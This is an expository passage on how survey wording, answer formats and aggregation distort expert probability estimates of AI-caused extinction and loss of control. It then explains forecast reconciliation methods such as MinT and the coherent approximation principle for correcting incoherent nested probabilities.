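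The health survey also bears on whether respondents might have read the AI control question as a conditional one. Tversky and Kahneman asked another 55 students what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and the mean answer was 59%. Students who had committed the fallacy gave a mean of 45% for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack. So they were not all simply answering the conditional question, though some may have been, and the others may have leaned towards it. The same comparison for the control question would require a group of researchers to also estimate how likely extinction is if humans cannot control advanced AI.

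### More detail, more probability

In one of the Linda results, separate groups each rated one of two descriptions of the same event, rather than a part and a whole. "Bank teller" got an average rating of 3.3, while "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" got 3.9. The mention of feminism made the same event seem more likely.

Tversky and Koehler built a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). In this theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, written s, which reflects the strength of the evidence that a person can bring to mind for it. The judged probability of A when the alternative is B is

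P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If B and C are separate events that together make up A, then spelling them out can add support but not remove it:

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) = s(B) + s(C).

Suppose "the flight leaves late" has a support of 2 and "the flight leaves on time" has a support of 8. The judged chance of a delay is then 2/(2+8), or 20%. If describing the delay as "late because of weather, a fault, a missing crew or anything else" raises its support to 4, the judged chance rises to 4/(4+8), or 33%, although the event is the same.

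In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". Perhaps they took the list as a hint that these causes were important. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was arbitrary, so it could not be a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added to more than 100%.

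Under support theory's inequality, the whole can't get more support than its parts combined, but a single part can get more support than the whole. The theory therefore allows a child to be judged more probable than its parent, though its main prediction is the milder one that parts judged one by one will sum to more than the whole. Anyone who collects separate probabilities for many routes to an AI catastrophe should expect this even when each estimate looks reasonable by itself.

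The theory also predicts that the probabilities people give an event and its opposite sum to exactly 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found sums both above and below 100% in their experiments. The formula above is therefore at best an approximation, though the effect of added detail does not depend on this part of the theory.

### The list of categories shapes the answers

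The same kind of distortion occurs when people divide a total among a list of causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with branches such as the battery, the ignition and the fuel system, and a last one for all other problems. One group of experienced mechanics saw all seven main branches and divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among them. Another group saw a version without three of the branches. The share of the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems", since leaving a cause off the diagram doesn't make it less likely. Only some of it did, and the rest went to the branches that remained. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause more important when it was split into two branches.

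The usual explanation is that people do not think of causes that are not listed. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* confirmed this and found that ambiguity about which cause belongs to which branch increases the bias. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but they still moved too little probability to the "other" category.

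Fox and Clemen showed that forgetting is not the only cause. They asked people about the next top-ranked American business school. Replacing "a school other than Wharton" with a sentence that named Chicago, Harvard and other obvious candidates did not raise the estimate, but giving each school its own line did. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), they propose that people start from an even split among the categories they are shown, such as 20% each for five categories, and then adjust too little.

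They tested this on members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose work includes asking experts for probabilities. Each member estimated how large the society would be in five years. Half received a form on which one of the five ranges was "more than 1,000 members", and the other half received a form on which four of the five ranges were above 1,000. MBA students did a similar task for the closing values of two stock indices. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report the medians in a chapter of Zwick and Rapoport's volume. The last column below comes from a simple model in which each estimate is a weighted average of an even split and the person's own belief.

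| Event | As a single category | As several categories | Weight on the even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The society has more than 1,000 members | 12% (1 of 5) | 27% (4 of 5) | 0.25 |
| The NASDAQ closes at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (3 of 4) | 0.5 |
| The Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 75% (3 of 4) | 1 |

The MBA students typically rated their knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0 out of 10, and their median answers were an even split. They knew more about the NASDAQ and relied on the form less, but still a good deal.

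A question that asks for a single probability can also make people think of a list of outcomes, often just "it happens" and "it doesn't". Fox and Rottenstreich asked students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked for the probability that the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday, which brings seven days to mind, the median was 15%. A 2025 replication by Ding and Feldman with 603 participants mostly confirmed the effect but found it weaker, according to Peer Community In, a platform for reviewing research.

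A pull toward an even split could explain why the AI Impacts survey had a mean of 9% for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes but about 16.6% for extinction or disempowerment. An even split gives 20% to "extremely bad", which was one of five boxes, and 50% to extinction or disempowerment, which had a single blank that suggests only yes or no. If respondents believed both events were equally likely, at around 5%, a weight of about 0.25 on the even split would produce the whole gap, the same weight as for the decision analysts. The weight would have to be somewhat higher if respondents thought "extremely bad" outcomes were more likely, as they should, because that category is broader. The calculation doesn't prove that this happened, since some weight would fit almost any gap, but the weight required here is an ordinary one.

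In the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, splitting the probability evenly among the five levels of harm would put 20% on catastrophe for each risk, close to the panel's highest figure of 21.5%. The experts may believe their estimates, but a pull towards 20% on every risk would help explain why the total is so far above 100%.

### Answer formats and round numbers

The answer format can matter more than any of this. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament team found that showing respondents example odds changed answers about human extinction from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude, about the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. If a survey asked about the parent event in one format and the child event in another, the effect of the format could easily outweigh any real difference between the events. Format cannot explain the gap between AI Impacts' general and control questions, because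 respondents answered both in the same way.

Question format also affects forecasts of dates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and others for the probability that this would happen within fixed numbers of years. Answers in both formats describe the same probability curve, but the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which is more accurate.

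Respondents without a settled estimate are probably the easiest to sway. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he doubts most participants in the AI Impacts survey were "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The control question includes one, at least loosely, and respondents gave higher answers to it.

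People also round their estimates to figures like 5% or 10%, because few can tell a 6% chance of extinction from a 7% chance. If someone rounds both answers by the same rule, a child at or below its parent stays at or below it. The order reverses only if they round inconsistently, for instance by turning 7% for the parent into 5% and 6% for the child into "about 10%". But even consistent rounding can make the children add up to more than the parent. If two children that never overlap are 3% each and their parent is 6%, rounding to the nearest five makes all three 5%, so the children add up to 10%, twice the parent.

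### What happens when coherent answers are combined

If every member of a panel answers both questions and gives the child no more than the parent, the child's median cannot exceed the parent's. Call the parent's median m. At least half of the members put the parent at m or lower, so they also put the child at m or lower, and the child's median is therefore at most m. (If the panel has an even number of members and the median is the midpoint of the two middle answers, the same reasoning applies to each of those two.) So if the child's median is higher than the parent's, at least one member's answers were incoherent.

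A single incoherent expert can push a panel's median for the child above its median for the parent. If three experts give the parent 5%, 5% and 10%, and the child 5%, 10% and 10%, only the second expert is incoherent, but the child's median is double the parent's. Medians can also be in the right order when an expert is incoherent. If the parent estimates are 2%, 10% and 20% and the child estimates are 4%, 5% and 8%, the medians are 10% and 5%, even though the first expert gave the child a higher probability than the parent.

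The guarantee disappears when separate panels estimate the parent and the child. Suppose one panel gives the parent 2%, 5% and 20%, and another gives the child 1%, 10% and 15%. The child's median is higher, but if the second panel would have given the parent 3%, 12% and 30%, everyone is coherent and the second panel is just more worried. Random assignment makes such differences smaller on average, but rounding can undo much of the benefit for medians. Suppose half of all researchers would answer 5% to both questions and the other half 10% to both. The median of any random panel with an odd number of members is then as likely to be 5% as 10%. Two such panels will have a median of 10% for the child and 5% for the parent a quarter of the time, however large they are. By contrast, the means of two 1,000-person panels would typically differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

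Partitions cause a further problem, even when every expert on a single panel is coherent. In the table below, each expert's estimates for the two children sum exactly to their estimate for the parent. The last three rows summarise each column, except under "Sum of the children", where they add the two summaries to the left.

| | Child 1 | Child 2 | Sum of the children | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
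| Expert A | 5% | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Expert B | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert C | 1% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Mean | 3⅔% | 3⅔% | 7⅓% | 7⅓% |
| Geometric mean | 2.9% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 7.1% |

The children's medians sum to 10%, but the parent's median is 6%. The children's medians can also sum to too little. If three experts each put 10% on a different danger and 0% on the other two, each danger has a median of 0%, while the parent's median is 10%. This could well happen with AI, because people who agree that the risk is serious often disagree about its source.

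The means add up only because the same people answered every question. If Expert A skips child 2, child 2's mean rises to 5%, and the children sum to 8⅔%. Means also give a lot of influence to extreme answers, which is why the means in the AI Impacts survey are so far above the medians. Geometric means are less sensitive to very high answers, but they don't add up.

### Telling the causes apart

Individual answers from people who gave both estimates usually show where the conflict comes from. If each person's answers are coherent, it comes from how the answers were summarized. If not, anyone can count the people whose answers conflict. But coherent answers from people who see both questions do not rule out the wording as a cause. In the health survey, Tversky and Kahneman cut the error rate from 65% to 31% by having students also estimate the percentage of men over 55 before they judged the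 combination. People who notice how the events are related may give consistent answers, but still give the part too high a probability when they judge it alone.

That count isn't possible for the general and control questions, because nobody saw both. Larger panels would help, because quadrupling the number of respondents halves the typical gap due to chance but doesn't change a gap due to judgement. A gap that remains could come from the added cause or from a misreading, and different wordings would distinguish the two. One random group could get a general question that mentions loss of control among other ways AI could cause extinction. The event would be the same, so a higher estimate would mean that people answering the original question had overlooked something. Another group could get a control question that makes clear that the loss of control is itself uncertain. If their estimate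 fell below the one for the general question, the most likely explanation would be that earlier respondents had taken the loss of control for granted.

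## How does hierarchical forecast reconciliation work?

Businesses often need forecasts of the same thing at several levels of detail. Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, mention a maker of disposable tableware that wanted forecasts for all paper plates, for each type of plate, and for each type at each outlet. Past sales always add up across these levels, because every plate sold at an outlet is also a plate sold by the company. Forecasts made separately for each level seldom add up. Total sales may follow a smooth trend while sales at one outlet vary erratically, so a forecaster may fit a different model to each, and each model makes its own errors. If the factory plans from the total forecast and the drivers plan from the outlet forecasts, they prepare for different numbers of plates.

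### Forecasting a single level

The two oldest methods forecast one level and calculate the others from it. In bottom-up forecasting, the company forecasts sales of each type of plate at each outlet and adds up the results. In top-down forecasting, it forecasts total sales and divides that forecast according to past shares, so an outlet that usually sells 3% of all plates gets 3% of it. Both methods always produce additive forecasts.

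Economists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether it is better to forecast a total directly or to add up forecasts of its parts. Grunfeld and Griliches argued in 1960 that detailed data contain so many errors that forecasting the total directly may be more accurate. Orcutt and colleagues replied in 1968 that adding up the data loses useful information. Later studies supported both sides, depending on the data.

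Top-down forecasting can also introduce bias, making forecasts wrong on average. Suppose a company separately forecasts sales of 1,000 plates in total, 600 in the north and 400 in the south, and all three forecasts are right on average. If past sales were split equally, the top-down method changes the regional forecasts to 500 each, which are wrong on average. Hyndman and colleagues prove that no top-down method is unbiased in general, even when the original forecasts are unbiased. Bottom-up forecasting avoids this problem, but it ignores the separate forecast of the total, which may be the best one available.

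### Using every forecast

Hyndman and colleagues proposed keeping the base forecasts from every level and finding the set of forecasts that best fits them while adding up across levels. Economists had done something similar for national accounts since the 1940s, when Stone and colleagues adjusted separate measurements of production, income and spending until they balanced.

The calculation starts from the summing matrix, S, a table that shows which of the most detailed quantities go into each total. For a parent with two children, it is:

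| | Child A | Child B |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1 | 1 |
| Child A | 1 | 0 |
| Child B | 0 | 1 |

If b lists values for the two children, multiplying it by S gives values for the parent and both children, and the parent always equals the sum of the children. Reconciliation therefore means choosing b so that Sb is as close as possible to the base forecasts, ŷ.

How close depends on how much we trust each forecast. The error covariance matrix, W, records this. Its diagonal contains the variance of each forecast's errors, which is large for an unreliable forecast. The other entries are covariances, which are positive when two forecasts tend to be too high or too low together. The method chooses b to minimise

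(ŷ − Sb)′W⁻¹(ŷ − Sb),

where the prime means swapping a matrix's rows and columns, and W⁻¹ is the inverse of W. If the errors are uncorrelated, this is the sum of the squared changes to the forecasts, each divided by that forecast's error variance. Changing an unreliable forecast therefore costs less than changing a reliable one.

At the minimum, a tiny change in b makes no difference to this sum, so its derivative is zero:

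S′W⁻¹(ŷ − Sb) = 0.

Solving for b and multiplying by S gives the reconciled forecasts, ỹ:

ỹ = S(S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹ŷ.

The formula works from right to left. W⁻¹ weights the base forecasts by their reliability, and S′ combines the evidence about each child from its own forecast and its parent's. The inverse in brackets turns this evidence into one value per child, and S adds up these values to get the parent's value.

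Hyndman and colleagues derived the formula by treating reconciliation as a regression, with the base forecasts as data and the children's expected values as the unknowns. In their version, W described how far the base forecasts fall from those expected values. W is unknown, so they assumed that the forecast errors are themselves additive. W then drops out of the formula, leaving ordinary least squares, which weights every forecast equally. The assumption can only be an approximation, because if the errors were exactly additive, the forecasts would be too, and there would be nothing to reconcile.

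Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series*, showed that the matrix in that regression cannot be estimated, because comparing forecasts with each other reveals the size of a mismatch but not which forecast caused it. They instead used the errors between forecasts and actual outcomes, which a company can calculate from its records. Their method, MinT (short for "minimum trace"), combines the base forecasts so that the results are unbiased and their errors have the smallest total variance. That total is the trace of the error covariance matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal.

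The solution is the formula above, with W now estimated from past forecast errors. Wickramasuriya (2021) later proved in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* that the regression and MinT give the same forecasts, although their matrices differ. Past forecast errors reflect both the forecaster's mistakes and the unpredictability of the future. The unpredictable part adds up across the hierarchy, as the outcomes do, so it does not affect how the method divides a mismatch.

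### An example with three estimates

In the AI Impacts survey, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% for the general question (the parent) and 10% for the question about humans losing control of AI (child A). A partition also requires child B, the chance that AI causes the outcome without humans losing control of it. The survey had no question about this, so the 2% used here is invented. The children add up to 12%, 7 percentage points more than the parent.

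With equal weights, W has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula reduces to two equations:

2a + b = 5 + 10 = 15

a + 2b = 5 + 2 = 7

The solution is 7.67% for child A and −0.33% for child B, which makes the parent 7.33%. The parent has risen and each child has fallen by 2.33 points, a third of the mismatch. The estimates are now additive, but they are still incoherent because one probability is negative and child A is still more likely than its parent.

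*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) presents MinT as the best weighted average of several candidate forecasts, which helps explain why child B's reconciled estimate is negative. The candidates for child B are its own estimate of 2% and the parent minus child A, which is 5% − 10% = −5%. The second has twice the error variance because it combines the errors of two estimates, so it gets half the weight. The weighted average is (2 × 2% − 5%)/3 = −0.33%.

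Another common choice of W bases each series' variance on the number of bottom-level series it sums. Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya list it among the standard options in *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection*. The parent sums two children, so its variance is 2 and each child's is 1. This makes sense if the children's errors are independent and equally large, and the parent's error is about as large as the error in their sum. The parent now takes half the mismatch and each child a quarter, giving 8.5% for the parent, 8.25% for child A and 0.25% for child B. These estimates are coherent, but child B's is barely above zero. If child B had started at 1%, the results would have been 8%, 8.5% and −0.5%.

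If we knew the typical size of each estimate's error, we could do better than either rule. Suppose the typical errors were 2 points for the parent, 4 for child A and 1 for child B. Their variances would be 4, 16 and 1, so we would assign 16/21 of the mismatch to child A, lowering it to 4.67%.

Correlation between the errors can change the answer just as much. Suppose the three errors have equal variances and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same pessimistic people answered every question. A shared error counts twice in the sum of the children but only once in the parent, so when the children add up to more than the parent, this suggests that all three estimates are too high. Correcting for that lowers the parent exactly as much as closing the gap raises it, so the parent stays at 5%, while child B falls to −1.5%.

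| Method | Parent | Child A | Child B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Bottom-up | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| Top-down, keeping the children's ratio of 10 to 2 | 5% | 4.17% | 0.83% |
| Equal weights | 7.33% | 7.67% | −0.33% |
| Number of series in each sum | 8.5% | 8.25% | 0.25% |
| Typical errors of 2, 4 and 1 points | 6.33% | 4.67% | 1.67% |
| Equal variances, correlations of 0.5 | 5% | 6.5% | −1.5% |

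All six methods give additive estimates, but the parent estimate ranges from 5% to 12% depending on the method. The base forecasts have a 7-point mismatch, and how to divide it depends on assumptions about their errors.

### Reconciliation as a projection

Geometrically, the three estimates are the coordinates of a point in space, and the additive sets, in which the parent equals A plus B, form a plane. Reconciliation with equal weights projects the base forecasts onto the nearest point on that plane, moving them at a right angle to it. Other choices of W change how distance is measured, so that moving an unreliable forecast by a given amount counts as a shorter distance.

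*Forecast reconciliation: A geometric view* (Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses this picture to prove that projection improves accuracy when the measure of error is weighted the same way as the projection. With equal weights, the proof is Pythagoras's theorem. The true values are additive, so they also lie on the plane. The base forecasts, the reconciled forecasts and the true values form a right-angled triangle. Its longest side runs from the base forecasts to the true values, so the reconciled forecasts are closer to the true values than the base forecasts are.

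This applies to the total error, not to each forecast. Suppose the true chances in the example are 5% for the parent, 4% for child A and 1% for child B. With equal weights, reconciliation reduces the total squared error from 37 to 20.67 squared points, but only the forecast for child A improves. The parent forecast was exactly right and is now 2.33 points too high, and the error for child B grows from 1 point to 1.33.

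With unequal weights, the theorem applies to the weighted error, and the ordinary squared error may grow in a particular case. Wickramasuriya proves that MinT does at least as well on average as the equal-weights method, both for each series and in total, if the base forecasts are unbiased and W is correct.

A very poor forecast can still make the others less accurate. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out some base forecasts and calculating those values from the rest. Without child A's estimate of 10%, the example would give 5% − 2% = 3% for child A and leave the other two unchanged. The result is coherent, but the method relies on knowing that child A's estimate was the poor one.

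### Removing negative values

Negative forecasts are also a problem for businesses, since sales can't be negative. *Optimal non-negative forecast reconciliation* (Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman, 2020) notes that MinT can produce them even when every base forecast is positive or zero. In the equal-weights example, replacing the negative value with zero gives 7.33%, 7.67% and 0%, which are no longer additive. *Non-Negative Forecast Reconciliation* (Girolimetto, 2025) points out this problem for the general case.

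Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman instead look for the nearest additive set with no negative values. In the example, child B becomes 0%, so the parent and child A must be equal. The value closest to both 5% and 10% is 7.5%, so both become 7.5%.

A quicker method sets negative children to zero and then recalculates the parent from the children, giving 7.67%, 7.67% and 0%. *Enhancements in cross-temporal forecast reconciliation, with an application to solar irradiance forecasts* (2022) explains that this always makes the child forecasts more accurate, because the true value cannot be below zero. The parent forecast does not always improve. In this example, it rises from 7.33% to 7.67%, which may be further from the truth.

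Girolimetto also tests a method that fixes the corrected values at zero and reconciles the rest again. In this case, the result is again 7.5%. (*Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* (2022) shows how to keep any chosen forecast fixed.) These shortcuts matter for companies with huge numbers of products. *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) reports that some standard optimisation programs could not solve its reconciliation problem when negative values were ruled out.

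Estimates of 7.5%, 7.5% and 0% are coherent, but they imply that AI could never cause extinction or severe disempowerment without humans losing control of it, a claim nobody made. The estimate for child B fell from 2% to 0% because the other two estimates conflicted, so an analyst who published the result would be ruling out a danger without any evidence about it.

Unlike sales, probabilities also have an upper limit. Suppose the base forecasts are 90% for the parent and 70% and 60% for its children. Reconciling them with equal weights makes the parent 103.3%, although none of the values is negative. Estimates of extinction are usually too low to exceed 100% this way, but forecasts of more likely events would need that limit as well.

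### Do AI risk estimates meet the assumptions?

The geometric guarantee requires the true values to be exactly additive. Plate sales always are. The outcomes in the three-estimate example are too, because if child A happens, the parent happens and child B does not, so 1 = 1 + 0. But this depends on having a partition, and most AI risk surveys do not provide one. AI Impacts did not ask about child B, and the result is sensitive to the estimate invented for it. If that estimate were 5% instead of 2%, equal weights would put the parent at 8.33%, one percentage point higher than before, and child A at 6.67%, one point lower.

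The 24 risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues overlap, so treating them as a partition would lower the experts' estimates to correct an error the experts had not made.

The proof that MinT is the best method also requires the base forecasts to be unbiased, meaning that their errors average to zero. A tourist board can check this against past visitor numbers, but nobody can check it for forecasts of human extinction. The psychological evidence gives a reason to doubt that those forecasts are unbiased, since people often give an event a higher probability when a question mentions a plausible cause.

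Reconciliation spreads such a bias to the other estimates. Suppose child A is 5 points too high, and the parent and child B are correct. With equal weights, reconciliation leaves child A 3.33 points too high, the parent 1.67 points too high and child B 1.67 points too low. The total squared error is smaller, but two estimates that had no bias now have one. Some methods do not assume unbiased forecasts. Ben Taieb and Koo introduced one in 2019 that learns the best adjustments from earlier forecasts and their outcomes, so it needs a long record.

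MinT also needs a record of past errors to estimate W. W contains three variances and three covariances for three series, and 630 separate numbers for the 35 series in one set of Australian tourism data. The software described in *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026) offers simpler versions that use only the variances, and others that shrink the estimated covariances towards zero when there are too few data to estimate them reliably.

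AI risk surveys have no past errors of this kind, because human extinction has never happened and nobody could record it if it did. An analyst could use the same people's errors on shorter-term questions, such as when AI would pass a certain test, but would have to assume that those errors are informative about their errors on extinction. The spread of answers in a survey is not a good substitute, because it measures disagreement, and a thousand researchers who all answered 5% could all be wrong.

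An analyst can always use equal weights or weights based on the number of series, because neither requires data on past errors. But both are assumptions about how reliable each estimate is, and choosing between them accounts for the entire difference between 7.33% and 8.5% for the parent.

### When the error record is unreliable

Companies with good records do not know W exactly either, and several recent papers try to allow for this. Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, point out that treating an estimated W as exact makes the reconciled forecasts look more certain than they are. Their method makes a rough guess at W from the errors of very simple forecasts, such as "the same as last year", then updates it with the errors of the real ones. On three sets of tourism data, the central forecasts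 were about as accurate as MinT's, but the ranges around them were better. Those ranges also widen when the mismatch between the base forecasts is larger, which does not happen under ordinary MinT.

Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, instead resample the past data 5,000 times to find a plausible range for each entry in the inverse of W. They then choose the adjustments that do best under the least favourable values in those ranges. This method was more accurate than MinT at every level for Walmart sales, but less accurate for tourism in Australian states and smaller areas. They suspect that the ordinary estimate of W was already good for the tourism data, so guarding against errors in it made the forecasts worse.

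*Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (Møller, Nystrup and colleagues, 2024) estimates the adjustments directly by comparing past mismatches with the errors that followed. If child A's forecasts were 4 points too high, on average, whenever the children's total exceeded the parent's forecast by 7, child A's forecast should be adjusted by 4/7 of the next mismatch. The method also gives a margin of error for that fraction.

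All three methods still need past outcomes. *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (2024) adapts MinT to short records, but even this version needs some past outcomes. If an analyst used Carrara and colleagues' method for extinction, there would be no errors to update the initial guess with, so that guess would determine the result.

### When estimates multiply instead of adding

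In some surveys, forecasters also estimate a conditional probability, such as the chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, involves a loss of control. The constraint then multiplies two estimates, which makes it nonlinear, so the sets of estimates that satisfy it form a curved surface instead of a flat plane.

Until recently, reconciliation methods dealt almost entirely with sums. Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*, extend them to relationships such as the unemployment rate, which is the number of unemployed people divided by the size of the labour force. They still look for the nearest point that satisfies the constraints, but there is generally no formula for it, so a computer has to search. (*Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) does the same for whole probability distributions.)

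Suppose a survey's estimates are 5% for the parent, 50% for the conditional probability and 10% for the child. The first two imply a child probability of 2.5%. With equal weights, the nearest consistent set is about 8.0% for the parent, 50.5% for the conditional probability and 4.0% for the child. This adjustment doesn't require an invented child B, and it puts the child below its parent, at about half the parent's probability.

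However, moving to the nearest point on a curved surface does not always reduce the error. If the true chances were 20%, 90% and 18%, this reconciliation would increase the total squared error from 1,889 to 1,901 squared points. Girolimetto and colleagues prove that their method improves accuracy when the truth is close enough to the reconciled forecasts. How close it must be depends partly on how sharply the surface curves.

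Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025) show in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation* that reconciliation is certain to improve the forecasts if the whole surface bends away from the base forecasts. This result does not apply to a surface defined by multiplying two probabilities, because that surface is shaped like a saddle, bending one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. For such cases, they offer a way to estimate the chance that reconciliation will help, but it requires a probability distribution for the true values.

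## What is the right correction when the numbers are probabilities of nested events?

For a parent event and a single child, coherence requires only that the child's probability be no higher than the parent's. Ordinary reconciliation instead enforces an equation, for example that regional trips sum to national trips. Many pairs of nested estimates are already coherent, so a suitable correction leaves those alone, moves incoherent ones no further than necessary, and keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

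### The region of coherent estimates

A pair of probabilities can be plotted as a point in a unit square, with the parent's probability on the horizontal axis and the child's on the vertical axis. The coherent pairs are the points on or below the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The median answers in the AI Impacts survey were 5% for the general question and 10% for the control question, so their point, (0.05, 0.10), lies just above the diagonal.

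De Finetti found a way to construct such a region for any list of events. Each combination of outcomes that could occur becomes a point, with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each that does not. A parent and its child, listed in that order, have three possible combinations: (0, 0) if neither happens, (1, 0) if only the parent does, and (1, 1) if both do. The combination (0, 1) is excluded because the child cannot happen without the parent. The three possible combinations are the corners of the triangle.

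Suppose a probability distribution gives 90% to neither event, 4% to the parent alone and 6% to both. The parent's probability is then 10% and the child's is 6%. This pair is the average of the three corners, weighted by 90%, 4% and 6%. The coherent pairs are exactly the weighted averages of the corners, a set mathematicians call the convex hull of the corners. "Convex" means that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it.

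Two children make the region three-dimensional, and its shape depends on how the events relate:

| How children A and B relate to the parent | Possible combinations (parent, A, B) | Shape of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | (0,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,0,1) | Flat triangle |
| They never overlap, and the list is incomplete | The same three and (1,0,0) | Solid with four corners |
| They may overlap, and they cover the parent | The same three and (1,1,1) | Solid with four corners |
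| They may overlap, and the list is incomplete | All five of the above | Pyramid with a square base |

Only a partition gives a flat region, a triangle that covers just part of the plane that ordinary reconciliation projects onto. The other regions have volume, so estimates can lie inside them and need no correction. For example, if causes of delay can overlap, the flight estimates of 10% for weather, 8% for faults and 15% for any delay can stay as they are. Forcing them to add up with equal weights would needlessly change them to 9%, 7% and 16%.

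### The coherent approximation principle

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, considered panels whose members estimate different but logically related events. The combined answers of such a panel will probably be incoherent. Osherson and Vardi's solution, the coherent approximation principle, is to choose the coherent estimates that differ least from everything the panel said. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, write it as a minimisation. If judge i gave event j the probability p̂ᵢⱼ, the principle chooses new values pᵢⱼ that minimise

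Σ (pᵢⱼ − p̂ᵢⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over every answer and the new values must all agree with one probability distribution. For a single judge, this is a projection onto the coherent region with equal weights. Osherson, Lane and colleagues, in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, tried a method of this kind on college students' estimates of weather events. None of the students was coherent, but the method found coherent estimates close to what each had said.

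If every judge is coherent and answers the same questions, the principle gives the ordinary average. If they answer different questions, each answer counts once, so an estimate based on more answers moves less. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,321 people gave the general question a mean of 16.2%, and 661 gave the control question a mean of 19.4%. The principle changes both means to 17.3%, which is closer to the general question's mean because twice as many people answered it. Minimising squared changes always leads to means, so this calculation doesn't use the medians of 5% and 10%.

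Pooling can also hide incoherence. Suppose one person gives the parent 5% and the child 10%, and another gives them 20% and 10%. The averages, 12.5% and 10%, are coherent, so the principle requires no correction. Correcting the first person's answers to 7.5% and 7.5% before averaging would give 13.75% and 8.75%. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) describes settings in which correcting before or after averaging gives the same result, as long as the measure of distance suits the method of averaging. With nested events, the order can matter even for squared distances and plain averages, because one person's coherent answers can offset another's incoherent ones.

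Applying the principle takes much more computation when there are many events. If n events can happen or fail to happen in any combination, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a direct calculation needs a probability for each. The 24 risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues have 16,777,216 combinations. Osherson and Vardi noted that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. One reason is that giving several complicated statements a probability of 100% each is coherent only if they can all be true together, which can be very hard to determine.

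Osherson and Vardi's approximate method took many hours for panels of a reasonable size. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues sped it up by correcting at most three related events at a time, such as "A", "B" and "A and B", and cycling through the groups until the estimates settled. They processed 1,598 forecasts about shares, from a panel of 47 business students, in about ten seconds. No step can worsen the Brier score, however the events turn out. The final estimates satisfy the constraints within each group but may still be incoherent as a whole.

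Simple nesting avoids most of this computation. If the 24 risks may overlap and together cover their parent, the parent's probability must be at least that of each risk and at most the sum of all 24. These 25 inequalities, plus the limits of 0 and 1, replace nearly 17 million combinations. Partitions are even easier to correct. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, corrected partitions whose probabilities came from several AI models in about a millisecond each. The computation becomes hard when a survey also includes questions about many combinations, such as "A and B but not C".

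### A better score whatever happens

Wanting to change the answers as little as possible is a reasonable motive, but it doesn't show that the new answers are any better. Predd and colleagues supplied a stronger reason in a theorem that they circulated in 2007 and published in 2009. It applies to every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, and it has two parts:

- If a set of estimates is incoherent, some coherent set gets a better score in every possible outcome.
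- If a set of estimates is coherent, no other set scores at least as well in every possible outcome.

De Finetti had established the connection for the Brier score. The theorem requires only a correct list of the combinations of events that can occur. Unlike the proof that MinT is the best method, it does not require unbiased forecasts or a record of past errors. It doesn't even require the events to have true probabilities. These weaker requirements make it much better suited to forecasts of human extinction.

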